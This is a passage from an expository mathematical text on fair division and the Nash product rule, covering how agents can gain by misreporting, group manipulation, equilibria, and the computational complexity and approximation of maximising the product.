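We can lower the ratio by discarding some of the goods. Let $f_i$ be the fraction of her bundle that agent $i$ would keep under the Partial Allocation mechanism, and let her keep $f_i^{\,c}$ instead, for some $c$ between 0 and 1. Suppose a lie multiplies the value of her bundle before the cut by $r$. Since Partial Allocation is truthful, the lie must also divide $f_i$ by at least $r$. Her overall gain is therefore at most a factor of

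$$r \cdot r^{-c} = r^{1-c} \le 2^{1-c},$$

and she keeps at least $e^{-c}$ of her proportionally fair value. With $c = \frac{1}{2}$, no lie gains more than 41%, and everyone keeps at least 61%. Bei and colleagues prove that no deterministic mechanism with the same limit on lying can guarantee everyone more than 71%.

### Lying in groups

People can also coordinate their lies. By the calculation above, the ratios of a group of $c$ liars add up to less than $2c$, so they cannot all double their values. If no member loses, each ratio is at least 1, so the largest is less than $2c-(c-1)=c+1$. Huang, Tao and colleagues prove both limits for divisible goods in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) and show that neither can be improved.

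Taking turns to pick indivisible goods also has an incentive ratio of 2 for a single liar, but it is much more vulnerable to groups. Suppose the first picker values goods A and B equally and takes A, the only good the second picker really wants. If the first picker agrees to take B instead, she loses nothing, and the second picker's value can rise by any factor. Maximising the product would have given A to the second picker anyway. Huang and colleagues show that when agents take turns, a group of $c$ can also find lies that multiply every member's value by nearly $c+1$.

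### Are other budget rules harder to exploit?

Aziz and colleagues compare the Nash product rule with three other rules. The *egalitarian rule* is the leximin rule applied to budgets. The *maximum payment rule* gives each voter an equal part of the budget. The project with the most supporters receives all of its supporters' money, those voters drop out, and the process repeats. The *fair utilitarian rule* also starts with the most popular projects, but it gives more and more weight to voters whose money is still unspent.

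Under all three rules, the possible gain from lying has no fixed limit. For the maximum payment rule, suppose 24 voters approve projects as follows: ten approve $\{b,c\}$, nine approve $\{a\}$, three approve $\{a,b\}$ and two approve $\{c\}$. Project $b$ has the most supporters, 13, so it receives their money. That leaves $c$ with the money of only two voters, or about 8% of the budget.

If one of those two claims to like $a$ as well, then $a$ also has 13 supporters. Suppose the tie goes to $a$. The ten voters who approve $\{b,c\}$ then still have their money, and $c$ has more remaining supporters than $b$, so $c$ gets 11 of the 24 parts, or 46%. The liar has multiplied her valuation by 5.5, and larger versions of the example give larger factors.

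Aziz and colleagues also simulated elections with ten projects and up to 100 voters. They generated ballots in three ways: voters approved projects at random, those close to their own position in a three-dimensional space, or those at the top of a noisy version of a common ranking. For each election, they recorded the most any voter could gain by lying. The table gives the results for 100 voters, with ranges across the three kinds of ballots.

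| Rule | Worst-case incentive ratio | Elections in which someone could gain | Average of the largest gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 2 | 100% | 11–18% |
| Egalitarian | grows with the number of projects | 97–100% | 73–74% |
| Fair utilitarian | grows with the number of voters | 70–92% | 10–17% |
| Maximum payment | grows with the number of voters | 89–99% | 29–152% |

In the simulations, somebody could almost always gain by lying to the Nash product rule, but not by much. The largest gain was 64%, whereas one voter could multiply her valuation by 37 under the maximum payment rule. The fair utilitarian rule did slightly better than the Nash product rule on average, so the Nash product rule is better only in the rare bad cases.

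These figures probably overstate what real voters would gain, because finding the best lie in an election with 100 voters meant trying about 1,000 false ballots for each voter, knowing everyone else's ballot. But the ballots were artificial, and real ones may have patterns that make lying easier.

### Could another fair rule have a lower ratio?

Aziz and colleagues prove that the ratio is at least 2 for every rule that satisfies average fair share. The same bound holds for every Pareto optimal rule that treats voters alike, treats projects alike, ignores projects that get no money, and guarantees every group its share of spending on projects that at least one of its members approves.

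It also holds for every rule that maximises a sum $\sum_i f(u_i)$ with $f$ increasing and strictly concave. This is surprising at first, because maximising the plain sum is truthful, and $f(x) = x^{0.999}$ is almost the plain sum. But an example with six voters shows what goes wrong. Their ballots are

$$\{x, b, c\},\quad \{x, a, c\},\quad \{x, a, b\},\quad \{z, a, b, c\},\quad \{z\},\quad \{z\}.$$

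Each project has exactly three supporters, so the valuations add up to 3 however we divide the budget. The plain sum therefore doesn't favour any division, but any concavity makes the rule choose equal valuations of $\frac{1}{2}$, which requires spending half on $x$ and half on $z$. If the fourth voter hides her interest in $z$, the projects $x$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ become interchangeable, and each gets the same amount. She likes three of these four projects and also $z$, so her valuation rises to at least $\frac{3}{4}$, a gain of at least 50%. Larger versions of this example bring the ratio of her new valuation to her old one up to 2.

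A rule can have a lower ratio if it gives up these properties. For instance, we could split most of the budget equally among all projects and allocate the rest by the Nash product rule. With ten projects, allocating one eleventh of the budget by the Nash product rule brings the ratio below $\frac{4}{3}$. But people's votes then affect only that eleventh of the budget.

### Would an agent notice the lie?

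The voter who hid her interest in the library needed to know roughly how the others would vote. Other lies don't require this knowledge, and in 2020 the economists Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed a test for them. It compares the best and worst outcomes that a given lie and an honest report could bring an agent, across all the reports the others might make. The lie is *obvious* if its worst outcome is better for her than the worst from honesty, or if its best outcome is better than the best from honesty.

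Suppose two heirs divide a piano and a clock, which the first heir values at 6 and 4. If the second heir cares mostly about the piano and the first is honest, the first gets the clock. But she could claim to want only the piano. Any allocation that gives the piano to the second heir then has a product of zero, so she gets it unless the second heir also wants nothing but the piano. In that case every allocation has a product of zero. If the rule breaks this tie in her favour, lying guarantees her 6, compared with 4 if she is honest.

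Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, prove that obvious lies exist however the rule breaks ties, and even if it uses lotteries. In their example with three agents and four goods, agent 1 values the goods at $(3.9, 3, 2, 0.9)$. If she is honest, the others might report $(0,1,0,0)$ and $(2,0,0,1)$. Agent 2 must then get good 2, and agent 1 must get good 3, which nobody else wants. That leaves goods 1 and 4 for agents 1 and 3 to divide:

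| Who gets goods 1 and 4 | Agent 1's value | Agent 3's value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 gets both | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Agent 1 gets good 1, agent 3 gets good 4 | 5.9 | 1 | 5.9 |
| Agent 1 gets good 4, agent 3 gets good 1 | 2.9 | 2 | 5.8 |
| Agent 1 gets both | 6.8 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 therefore gets only good 3, worth 2 to her. This is also the worst she can get by being honest.

Suppose she reports $(2,2,1,1)$ instead. She can then never end up with only good 3 or only good 4. If she got only good 4, some other agent would have at least two of the remaining three goods. If that agent had both good 1 and good 2, the allocation would violate EF1, but an allocation that maximises the product always satisfies EF1.

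Otherwise, that agent has one of the first two goods, which the agent values at $s$, and good 3, which the agent values at $t$. Moving the good worth $s$ to agent 1 would change the two agents' part of the product from $1 \cdot (s+t)$ to $3t$, so the rule would do it unless $s \ge 2t$. Moving good 3 instead would change it to $2s$, so the rule would do that unless $t \ge s$. Both conditions can hold only if $s$ and $t$ are zero, and then the goods should go to agent 1 anyway. The same argument rules out agent 1 getting only good 3. After the lie, her worst bundle is therefore goods 3 and 4, worth 2.9 to her.

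Taking turns has no obvious lies. An honest agent does worst when everyone else ranks the goods exactly as she does, and no other report would do better against such rivals. Maximising the minimum valuation has obvious lies. If each agent's values add up to the same total, maximising the sum also has obvious lies with two agents, but maximising the sum has none with three or more agents and suitable tie-breaking.

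This is a weak reason to abandon the product for indivisible goods, because the test depends heavily on unlikely reports. Psomas and Verma show how to convert any procedure that is EF1 and Pareto optimal into one that keeps both properties and has no obvious lies. The new procedure differs from the old one only in some cases where somebody reports a value of zero for a good, so we can keep maximising the product whenever all reported values are positive. The rare exceptions make the worst outcome of a lie as bad as the worst outcome of honesty, but in ordinary cases a well-informed agent can still gain from the same lies as before.

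With divisible goods, lying can't improve an agent's worst case. If she is honest, she always gets at least $1/n$ of her value for all the goods. If the others all report her true valuation, each of them gets at least $1/n$ by that valuation, so she gets at most $1/n$ whatever she reports.

### What if everybody lies?

If several agents lie, they may all do worse than the gains of a single liar would suggest. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of reports at which no agent can gain by changing only her own. It is another of John Nash's ideas, separate from the product. Brânzei and colleagues measure the damage by comparing the largest possible geometric mean of the true valuations with the one in the worst equilibrium.

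In the two-good example, where the agents value the goods at $(8,2)$ and $(6,4)$, there is an equilibrium whenever both report $(a, 10-a)$ for the same $a$ between 6 and 8. This assumes that the rule breaks ties in the way both agents prefer. Their true values are then

$$v_1 = \frac{40}{a}, \qquad v_2 = 10 - \frac{30}{a}.$$

At $a = 6$ these are $(6.67, 5)$, the same as if both agents had been honest. At $a = 7$ both are 5.71, as in the division that maximises the minimum. At $a = 8$, the worst of these equilibria, they are $(5, 6.25)$, and lying lowers the geometric mean by only about 3%, from 5.77 with honest reports to 5.59.

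For additive valuations in general, Brânzei and colleagues prove that the largest geometric mean is at most twice the one in any equilibrium. The proof uses the prices from the market with equal incomes, in which each agent has one unit of toy money:

1. Suppose that agent $i$ switched from her equilibrium report to her true values for the goods she would get in the best allocation, and reported zero for the rest. If her bundle from the best allocation costs $k_i$ at the resulting prices, she can afford a fraction $1/k_i$ of it.
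2. She doesn't gain by switching, since the reports are in equilibrium. Her value in the best allocation is therefore at most $k_i$ times her value in the equilibrium.
3. Her switch can push prices up by at most 1 in total, because that is all the money she has. So $k_i$ is at most 1 plus the cost of the same bundle at the equilibrium prices.
4. At the equilibrium prices, all the bundles together cost $n$, the total amount of money. The numbers $k_i$ therefore add up to at most $2n$. Their average is at most 2, and so is their geometric mean.

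The true worst case lies between $e^{1/e} \approx 1.445$ and this bound of 2. The lower figure comes from an example in which about 37% of the agents each want only one good. Most of the others each have their own favourite good, which they can get for little toy money by understating how much they value it. They then spend nearly all of their toy money on the first group's goods, which they hardly value. The first group ends up with about 37% of what it could have had, while the others gain almost nothing.

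### Goods that people need together

The losses can be much larger when agents need goods in fixed proportions. Brânzei and colleagues show that the geometric mean in equilibrium can then be $n$ times smaller than the maximum.

For example, suppose that each of $n$ teams needs a different machine, but every team claims to need equal time on all $n$ machines. Each team then gets $1/n$ of the time on every machine. If one team switches to the truth, it still gets only $1/n$ of the time on the machine it needs, because the other teams falsely claim to depend on that machine just as much. Each team would get the whole of the machine it needs if they all told the truth, but no team can gain by doing so alone.

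The *Trading Post* mechanism, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in the 1970s, avoids this trap. Agents don't report valuations at all. Each divides her toy money between the goods as she likes, and gets a share of each good in proportion to what she spent on it. If the teams spread their money evenly over the machines, a team could put all of its money on the machine it needs. It would then get

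$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)/n} = \frac{n}{2n-1}$$

of that machine, or just over half, instead of $1/n$. Spreading money evenly is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Pretending to need a good now costs money that the agent could have spent on something she wants.

Trading Post has the same bounds as the market mechanism for additive valuations, but its bound of 2 holds for all concave valuations. For goods needed in fixed proportions, the loss can be as small as we like if agents must spend some tiny minimum amount on a good to get any of it. Without this minimum, there may be no equilibrium. If memory is plentiful and processors are scarce, for example, everyone wants to spend almost nothing on memory, and can always gain by spending slightly less. In both mechanisms, if agents have equal toy money, each gets at least $1/n$ of her value for all the goods in every equilibrium (or nearly that much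 with the minimum).

This compares well with the 37% that Partial Allocation guarantees. The comparison is not quite fair, because Trading Post's guarantees apply only once people have found an equilibrium, whereas under a truthful mechanism they can simply be honest. Trading Post makes finding one easier, since each agent only needs to know the total that the others spend on each good.

*Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation* (Plaut, 2019) eliminates the remaining loss for communication networks. Each user sends data along a fixed path, and her value is the smallest bandwidth she gets on any link in that path. Plaut replaces the minimum amount with a special bid, and proves that an equilibrium always exists and that every equilibrium without randomised bids maximises the product exactly.

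A change to the spending limit makes the same mechanism maximise other measures of welfare. If $b_{ij}$ is the amount that user $i$ bids on link $j$, the usual limit is that her bids add up to at most 1. Replacing it with

$$\sum_j b_{ij}^{\,1-p} \le 1$$

leads to equilibria that maximise the $p$-mean, for any $p$ below 1. At $p = 0$, this is the usual limit, and the mechanism maximises the product. Plaut also proves that no truthful mechanism without payments can always maximise the product in these networks, or any other $p$-mean. Only the minimum valuation allows it.

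## Can the product be maximised in reasonable time, and truthfully?

In Plaut's mechanism, the users find the best outcome themselves by adjusting their bids. In most of the other mechanisms, somebody must use the reported valuations to compute the outcome with the largest product. How hard this is depends mainly on whether the goods are divisible.

Maximising the product is easy when goods are divisible and valuations are additive. The sum of logarithms is concave, so any locally best allocation is also the best overall. Standard solvers for the Eisenberg–Gale programme get as close to the maximum as we like in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

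When goods are indivisible, an allocation can't be improved by shifting small fractions of a good from one person to another, and checking every allocation takes too long. Three people can divide 30 pieces of furniture in $3^{30}$ ways, or about 206 trillion.

### Two heirs and a hard sum

Maximising the product is hard even for two agents with the same additive valuation, as Dobzinski and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on subadditive valuations. This is because of its link to *Subset Sum*, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a given list add up to a given target.

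Suppose that the goods are worth $2T$ in total to each agent. If one agent's bundle is worth $v$, the product is

$$v(2T - v) = T^2 - (v - T)^2.$$

The product reaches $T^2$, where $T$ is half the total, only if some of the goods add up to exactly $T$. Goods worth 3, 5, 6 and 8 allow a product of $11 \cdot 11 = 121$, because $3 + 8 = 5 + 6$. Goods worth 3, 5, 6 and 10 allow only $11 \cdot 13 = 143$, which is less than $12^2 = 144$. Anyone who can find the largest product can therefore tell whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. For a target $t$ other than half the total $s$, we add one more good worth $|s - 2t|$, and the enlarged list splits equally exactly when some of the original numbers add up to $t$.

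Subset Sum is *NP-hard*, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists (P ≠ NP).

This kind of hardness arises only when the numbers have many digits. If three people each divide 1,000 points between the goods, as on Spliddit, we can go through the goods one at a time and keep a table. For each pair of totals the first two people could have so far, the table records the largest total the third could have. It never has more than about a million entries, so a computer can fill it quickly. If the numbers are long, we can keep the table small by merging totals that differ by a tiny percentage, and we can make the resulting loss in the product as small as we like. But the table grows exponentially with the number of people.

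### How close can a fast algorithm get?

An algorithm approximates the maximum *within a factor of $\alpha$* if it always achieves a geometric mean of at least $1/\alpha$ of the largest possible one. For additive valuations and any number of agents, the best factor is about $e^{1/e} \approx 1.445$, which guarantees 69% of the maximum.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor below $\sqrt{8/7} \approx 1.069$. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) raised this limit to 1.076, assuming the *unique games conjecture*. Roughly, the conjecture is that, for a certain kind of labelling puzzle, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some labelling satisfies nearly all the constraints from puzzles in which every labelling violates nearly all of them.

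The proof uses some large goods, enough for two thirds of the agents, and many small goods, each of which only four agents want. In the ideal allocation, every small good goes to somebody without a large one, and the remaining third of the agents share the small goods equally. The construction hides which agents should get the large goods. If a more or less random two thirds get them, all four agents who want a particular small good already have a large one with probability $(2/3)^4 = 16/81$. That fraction of the small goods' value goes to waste. A third of the agents therefore share only $65/81$ of it, and the geometric mean falls by a factor of

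$$\Big(\frac{81}{65}\Big)^{1/3} \approx 1.076.$$

### The configuration programme

A natural way to approximate the maximum is to solve the easier problem in which goods can be split, then round the answer so that each good goes to one agent. The Eisenberg–Gale programme is a bad starting point for this, because its optimum can be far higher than anything achievable with whole goods. In a talk at ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University, László Végh gave an example in which one good is worth far more than all the others. Suppose that two agents both value one good at 10,000 and another at 1. If they can split the goods, each gets a value of about 5,000. If they can't, the largest possible geometric mean of their values is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \cdot 1} = 100$.

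The *configuration programme* splits each agent's chances between whole bundles. Let $y_{i,S}$ be the share of the time that agent $i$ gets exactly the bundle $S$. The programme is

$$\max \sum_i w_i \sum_S y_{i,S} \ln v_i(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_S y_{i,S} = 1, \qquad \sum_i \sum_{S \ni j} y_{i,S} \le 1, \qquad y_{i,S} \ge 0.$$

Each agent has one bundle at all times, and the fractions of time for which agents hold any good $j$ add up to at most 1. In Végh's example, each agent gets the valuable good half of the time and the other good the other half. The average logarithm is $\frac{1}{2}\ln 10{,}000 = \ln 100$, which corresponds exactly to the true maximum.

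With 30 goods, each agent has over a billion possible bundles. *A Note on Approximating Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Additive Valuations* (Feng and Li, 2024) nevertheless shows how to solve the programme almost exactly in polynomial time. In April 2026, Feng and colleagues found a much smaller programme that works as well for this purpose. It treats as indivisible only the most valuable part of each agent's share, up to the equivalent of one whole good.

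The solution gives each agent a share of each good. To round it, Feng and Li list an agent's goods from most to least valuable and cut the list into groups whose shares add up to one. Suppose she has half of each of four goods, A, B, C and D, in that order, so her groups are A with B and C with D. A lottery gives her exactly one good from each group, with probabilities equal to her shares. She might get A and C or B and D, but she can't end up with only C and D, or with nothing.

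If we remove the best good from any bundle she might get, every other bundle she might get is at least as valuable to her as what remains, because its good from the first group is worth at least as much as any good from the second group, and so on down the list. So if many copies of her received these bundles in proportion to their probabilities, the allocation among the copies would be EF1. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* proves that when everyone has the same additive valuation, every EF1 allocation reaches at least $e^{-1/e}$ of the largest geometric mean. Rounding therefore lowers the expected logarithm of her value by at most $1/e$. The weights sum to 1, so the weighted sum of logarithms also falls by at most $1/e$, which gives the factor $e^{1/e}$ whether or not the weights are equal.

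### Where the loss comes from

The number $1/e$ comes from a worst case in which all but a fraction $q$ of the copies get one very valuable good each, and the other goods are many and very small. The best allocation gives all the small goods to the copies without a valuable good. An EF1 allocation can instead spread them evenly over all the copies, which leaves those without a valuable good with only a fraction $q$ of the small goods they could have had and hardly helps the rest. The average logarithm falls by $q \ln(1/q)$, which is largest at $q = 1/e$, where it equals $1/e$.

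In July 2026, Viswanathan used this structure to reduce the factor slightly for equal weights. The rounding loses the full $1/e$ on average only if nearly every agent's share is close to the worst case. If the agents disagree about which goods are very valuable, the algorithm can improve the allocation by moving shares of a good to agents who value it more. If they agree, it first allocates the valuable goods by lottery, then takes small goods from the winners' shares and gives them to the agents who missed out.

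This was the first improvement since 2018, but Viswanathan estimates it at around $10^{-80}$ and doubts that the technique could yield more than 0.001. It matters because it shows that $e^{1/e}$ is not a barrier when the weights are equal. For unequal weights, Bei, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Social Welfare with Submodular Valuations*, show that the configuration programme's answer can exceed the true maximum by a factor of almost $e^{1/e}$, so comparing an algorithm's result with that answer alone cannot prove a better guarantee.

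### Other valuations

Researchers have also studied narrower and wider classes of valuations. A valuation is *lexicographic* if it is additive and each good is worth more than all the lower-ranked goods together, as with values of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A valuation is *subadditive* if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. All submodular and XOS valuations are subadditive.

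An agent with a subadditive valuation may have a separate value for every bundle, which is too many to report, so algorithms use queries instead. A *value query* returns her value for one bundle, and a *demand query* returns the bundle she would buy at given prices. The table gives the best factors for polynomial-time algorithms, omitting arbitrarily small additions.

| Valuations | Factor with equal weights | Factor with unequal weights | Limit on any such algorithm |
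|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.0004 |
| Additive | just under 1.445 | 1.445 | 1.069, or 1.076 under the unique games conjecture |
| Submodular | 3.56 | 3.56 | 1.582 |
| Subadditive, with demand queries | a constant | grows with the inequality of the weights | 2 |

The lexicographic results come from *Easier, but Not Easy* (Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav, 2026). The maximum depends on the agents' values as well as their rankings. Suppose agent 1 values four goods at $(8, 4, 2, 1)$ and agent 2 values them at $(70, 40, 20, 1)$. The largest product is $9 \cdot 60 = 540$, reached by giving agent 1 the first and last goods. Giving the last good to agent 2 instead lowers the product to $8 \cdot 61 = 488$. The paper shows how to find the exact maximum for any fixed number of agents if everyone ranks the goods in the same order, or if each agent values each good at least twice as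 much as the next one.

For submodular valuations with equal weights, *Approximating Nash Social Welfare by Matching and Local Search* (Garg, Husić and colleagues, 2022) achieves a factor of about 4. Bei and colleagues reduced the factor to 3.56 and extended the result to unequal weights, where the previous factor was 233. *Approximating Nash Social Welfare under Submodular Valuations through (Un)Matchings* (2019) gives a lower limit on the factor of $e/(e-1) \approx 1.582$, which holds even for a fixed number of agents.

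Dobzinski and colleagues found the first constant factor for subadditive valuations. Their algorithm serves the agents in rounds, and some of them do badly. But suppose that half of the agents get half of their target values, a quarter get a quarter, an eighth get an eighth, and so on. The geometric mean is then still

$$\Big(\frac{1}{2}\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\frac{1}{4}\Big)^{1/4}\Big(\frac{1}{8}\Big)^{1/8}\cdots = \frac{1}{4}$$

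of that of the targets. The other steps lose much more, and the proven factor is about 375,000, so this result shows only that some constant is possible.

In November 2026, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*, extended this to unequal weights. Their factor is a constant multiplied by

$$\Gamma(w) = \prod_i (n w_i)^{w_i/2}.$$

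This is 1 if the weights are equal. With 100 agents, it is about 2.2 if one agent has half of the weight and the others share the rest equally, and about 9.5 if that agent has 99%. It never exceeds $\sqrt{n}$. Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that makes a polynomial number of queries can do much better in the worst case. Very unequal weights therefore make the problem harder for subadditive valuations, but not for submodular ones.

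Goods that are worth more together than apart, like a left and a right shoe, fall outside these classes. *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* (2025) shows that even approximating the maximum is NP-hard for valuations in which each good adds more value the more goods an agent already has.

### Why a good approximation need not be truthful

The proof that percentage fees make maximising the product truthful requires the rule to choose an outcome with the largest product. Suppose agent 2 values outcomes $a$ and $b$ equally. An approximation algorithm might choose $b$ when agent 1 reports $(5, 4)$ and $a$ when she reports $(4, 5)$. Both choices reach 80% of the largest product, but each gives her the outcome she reports valuing less.

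No percentage fees can fix this. Let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the shares of her value that she keeps under the two outcomes. Honesty is optimal in both cases only if

$$4s_b \ge 5s_a \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4s_a \ge 5s_b,$$

which is impossible when both shares are positive. An algorithm that rounds a fractional solution has no built-in protection against such reversals.

We could also take a fast truthful mechanism that approximates the sum under fixed payments and apply it to the logarithms of the valuations. But such mechanisms usually guarantee a percentage of the largest sum, which can allow a large loss in the geometric mean. As we saw earlier, values of 250,000 instead of 1,000,000 reach 90% of the largest sum of logarithms but only a quarter of the largest geometric mean. The percentage also depends on the units. It falls to 80% if we state the same values in thousands, and in millions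 the largest sum is zero, but the geometric mean falls by a factor of four in every case. A guarantee would carry over if it limited the absolute loss in the sum of logarithms.

### Searching a smaller set exactly

A *maximal-in-range mechanism* avoids the problem by fixing a limited set of allocations before anybody reports, then maximising the product exactly over that set. It also computes the percentage fees using only those allocations. The original proof of truthfulness still applies because these allocations are the only possible outcomes. It is hard to find a set that is small or simple enough to search but always contains a good allocation.

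In their paper on percentage fees, Dobzinski and colleagues combine two such sets for $n$ agents with subadditive valuations and $m$ goods. In the *single-good allocations*, each agent gets one good. Finding the best of these is a matching problem in which pairing agent $i$ with good $j$ scores $\ln v_i(j)$, and long-known algorithms solve it quickly. Let $O_i$ be agent $i$'s bundle in the allocation with the largest product. By subadditivity, the best good in $O_i$ is worth at least $1/|O_i|$ of the whole bundle to her. The bundles contain $m/n$ goods on average, and the geometric mean of their sizes is no larger than this average, so the best single-good allocation loses a factor of at most $m/n$ in the geometric mean of the agents' values.

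The *bundle allocations* do better when there are many goods per agent. The mechanism puts each good at random into one of $n^2$ bundles and gives each agent one bundle. For each agent $i$, at least one of the $n^2$ bundles contains a part of $O_i$ worth at least $1/n^2$ of $O_i$'s value to her. This bundle is her target. The sets $O_i$ don't overlap, so the agents' targets are independent, and two given agents have the same target with probability $1/n^2$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of agents, so with probability above one half, no two agents share a target. Each agent can then get her own target, which gives a factor of $n^2$.

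The mechanism searches both kinds of allocation, so its approximation factor is the smaller of $m/n$ and $n^2$, which is never more than $m^{2/3}$. With 10 agents and 1,000 goods, both numbers are 100, so the guarantee is 1% of the maximum. Drawing many random sets of bundles in advance and searching them all makes it very unlikely that every set is a poor one. This doesn't affect truthfulness, whereas picking the best result from several runs of an ordinary truthful mechanism can.

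Dobzinski and colleagues improve the bound to about $m^{1/2}\ln m$ by using $2n$ random bundles. Each agent gets either a whole bundle or a single good from outside the others' bundles. If one good makes up a substantial part of $O_i$'s value to agent $i$, she can have that good. Otherwise the value is spread over many goods, and a typical random bundle contains a reasonable part of it. At most $n$ bundles contain a good that an agent needs on its own, which leaves at least $n$ bundles for the other agents.

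The search takes exponential time, because the mechanism must try every way of choosing which agents get whole bundles and which bundles they get. There are about 30 million cases for 10 agents and 4 quadrillion for 20. Ignoring constants, $m^{1/2}\ln m$ is smaller than $m^{2/3}$ only when there are more than about 24 million goods, so the improvement is of theoretical interest. The factor $m^{1/2}\ln m$ is close to the best possible with value queries, since no algorithm, truthful or not, can beat a factor of order $\sqrt{m}$ for subadditive valuations with a polynomial number of them.

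### A few agents

For a fixed number $n$ of agents with additive or XOS valuations, Dobzinski and colleagues achieve an approximation factor of almost exactly $n$. Their mechanism searches a list of roughly $m^n$ allocations of the $m$ goods, chosen so that for any $n$ goods, every way of assigning them to the agents appears equally often. With two agents and three goods, four allocations are enough: agent 1 gets all three goods, only the first, only the second or only the third, and agent 2 gets the rest. For any two of the goods, each of the four possible assignments appears once.

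The product of the agents' values for their bundles $O_i$ expands into a sum of terms, each involving one good for each agent. A random allocation from the list gives all $n$ agents their goods in a given term with probability $1/n^n$. The average product over the list is therefore at least $1/n^n$ of the maximum, and so is the product of the best allocation on the list. The geometric mean of the agents' values in that allocation is at least $1/n$ of the maximum, or half when there are two agents.

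That is much worse than the nearly 100% that the table with merged totals achieves for two honest agents with additive valuations. But Dobzinski and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time maximal-in-range mechanism can beat the factor $n$ by any fixed margin, unless NP is contained in P/poly. P/poly is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time given a hint that depends only on the length of the input. Like P = NP, this containment would be very surprising.

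The proof first shows that the number of allocations in the set must grow exponentially with the number of goods. Suppose there are two agents and 1,000 goods, and a coin toss decides which agent wants each good. To reach 60% of the maximum, the mechanism usually needs an allocation that gives about 600 goods to the agent who wants them. Any one allocation does this with probability below one in a billion, so the set must contain a vast number of allocations to cover most cases.

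By a combinatorial lemma, a set this large must contain every possible division of some substantial group of goods between some two agents. We can then take any problem with two agents and additive valuations, use this group as its goods, and make all other goods worthless to those two agents. If there are more than two agents, we let each of the others want a single good from outside the group and try all the possibilities. The mechanism finds the best allocation in its set exactly, so it would solve the two-agent problem and therefore Subset Sum. The hint is needed because the lemma proves that the group exists but doesn't identify the goods in it.

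The limit doesn't apply to other kinds of truthful mechanism. It also relies on Subset Sum, and therefore on numbers with many digits. If three siblings' values are whole numbers that add up to 1,000, the table from the start of this section finds the largest product of any allocation. The same method gives the best product for each pair of siblings, which is all that the percentage fees require.
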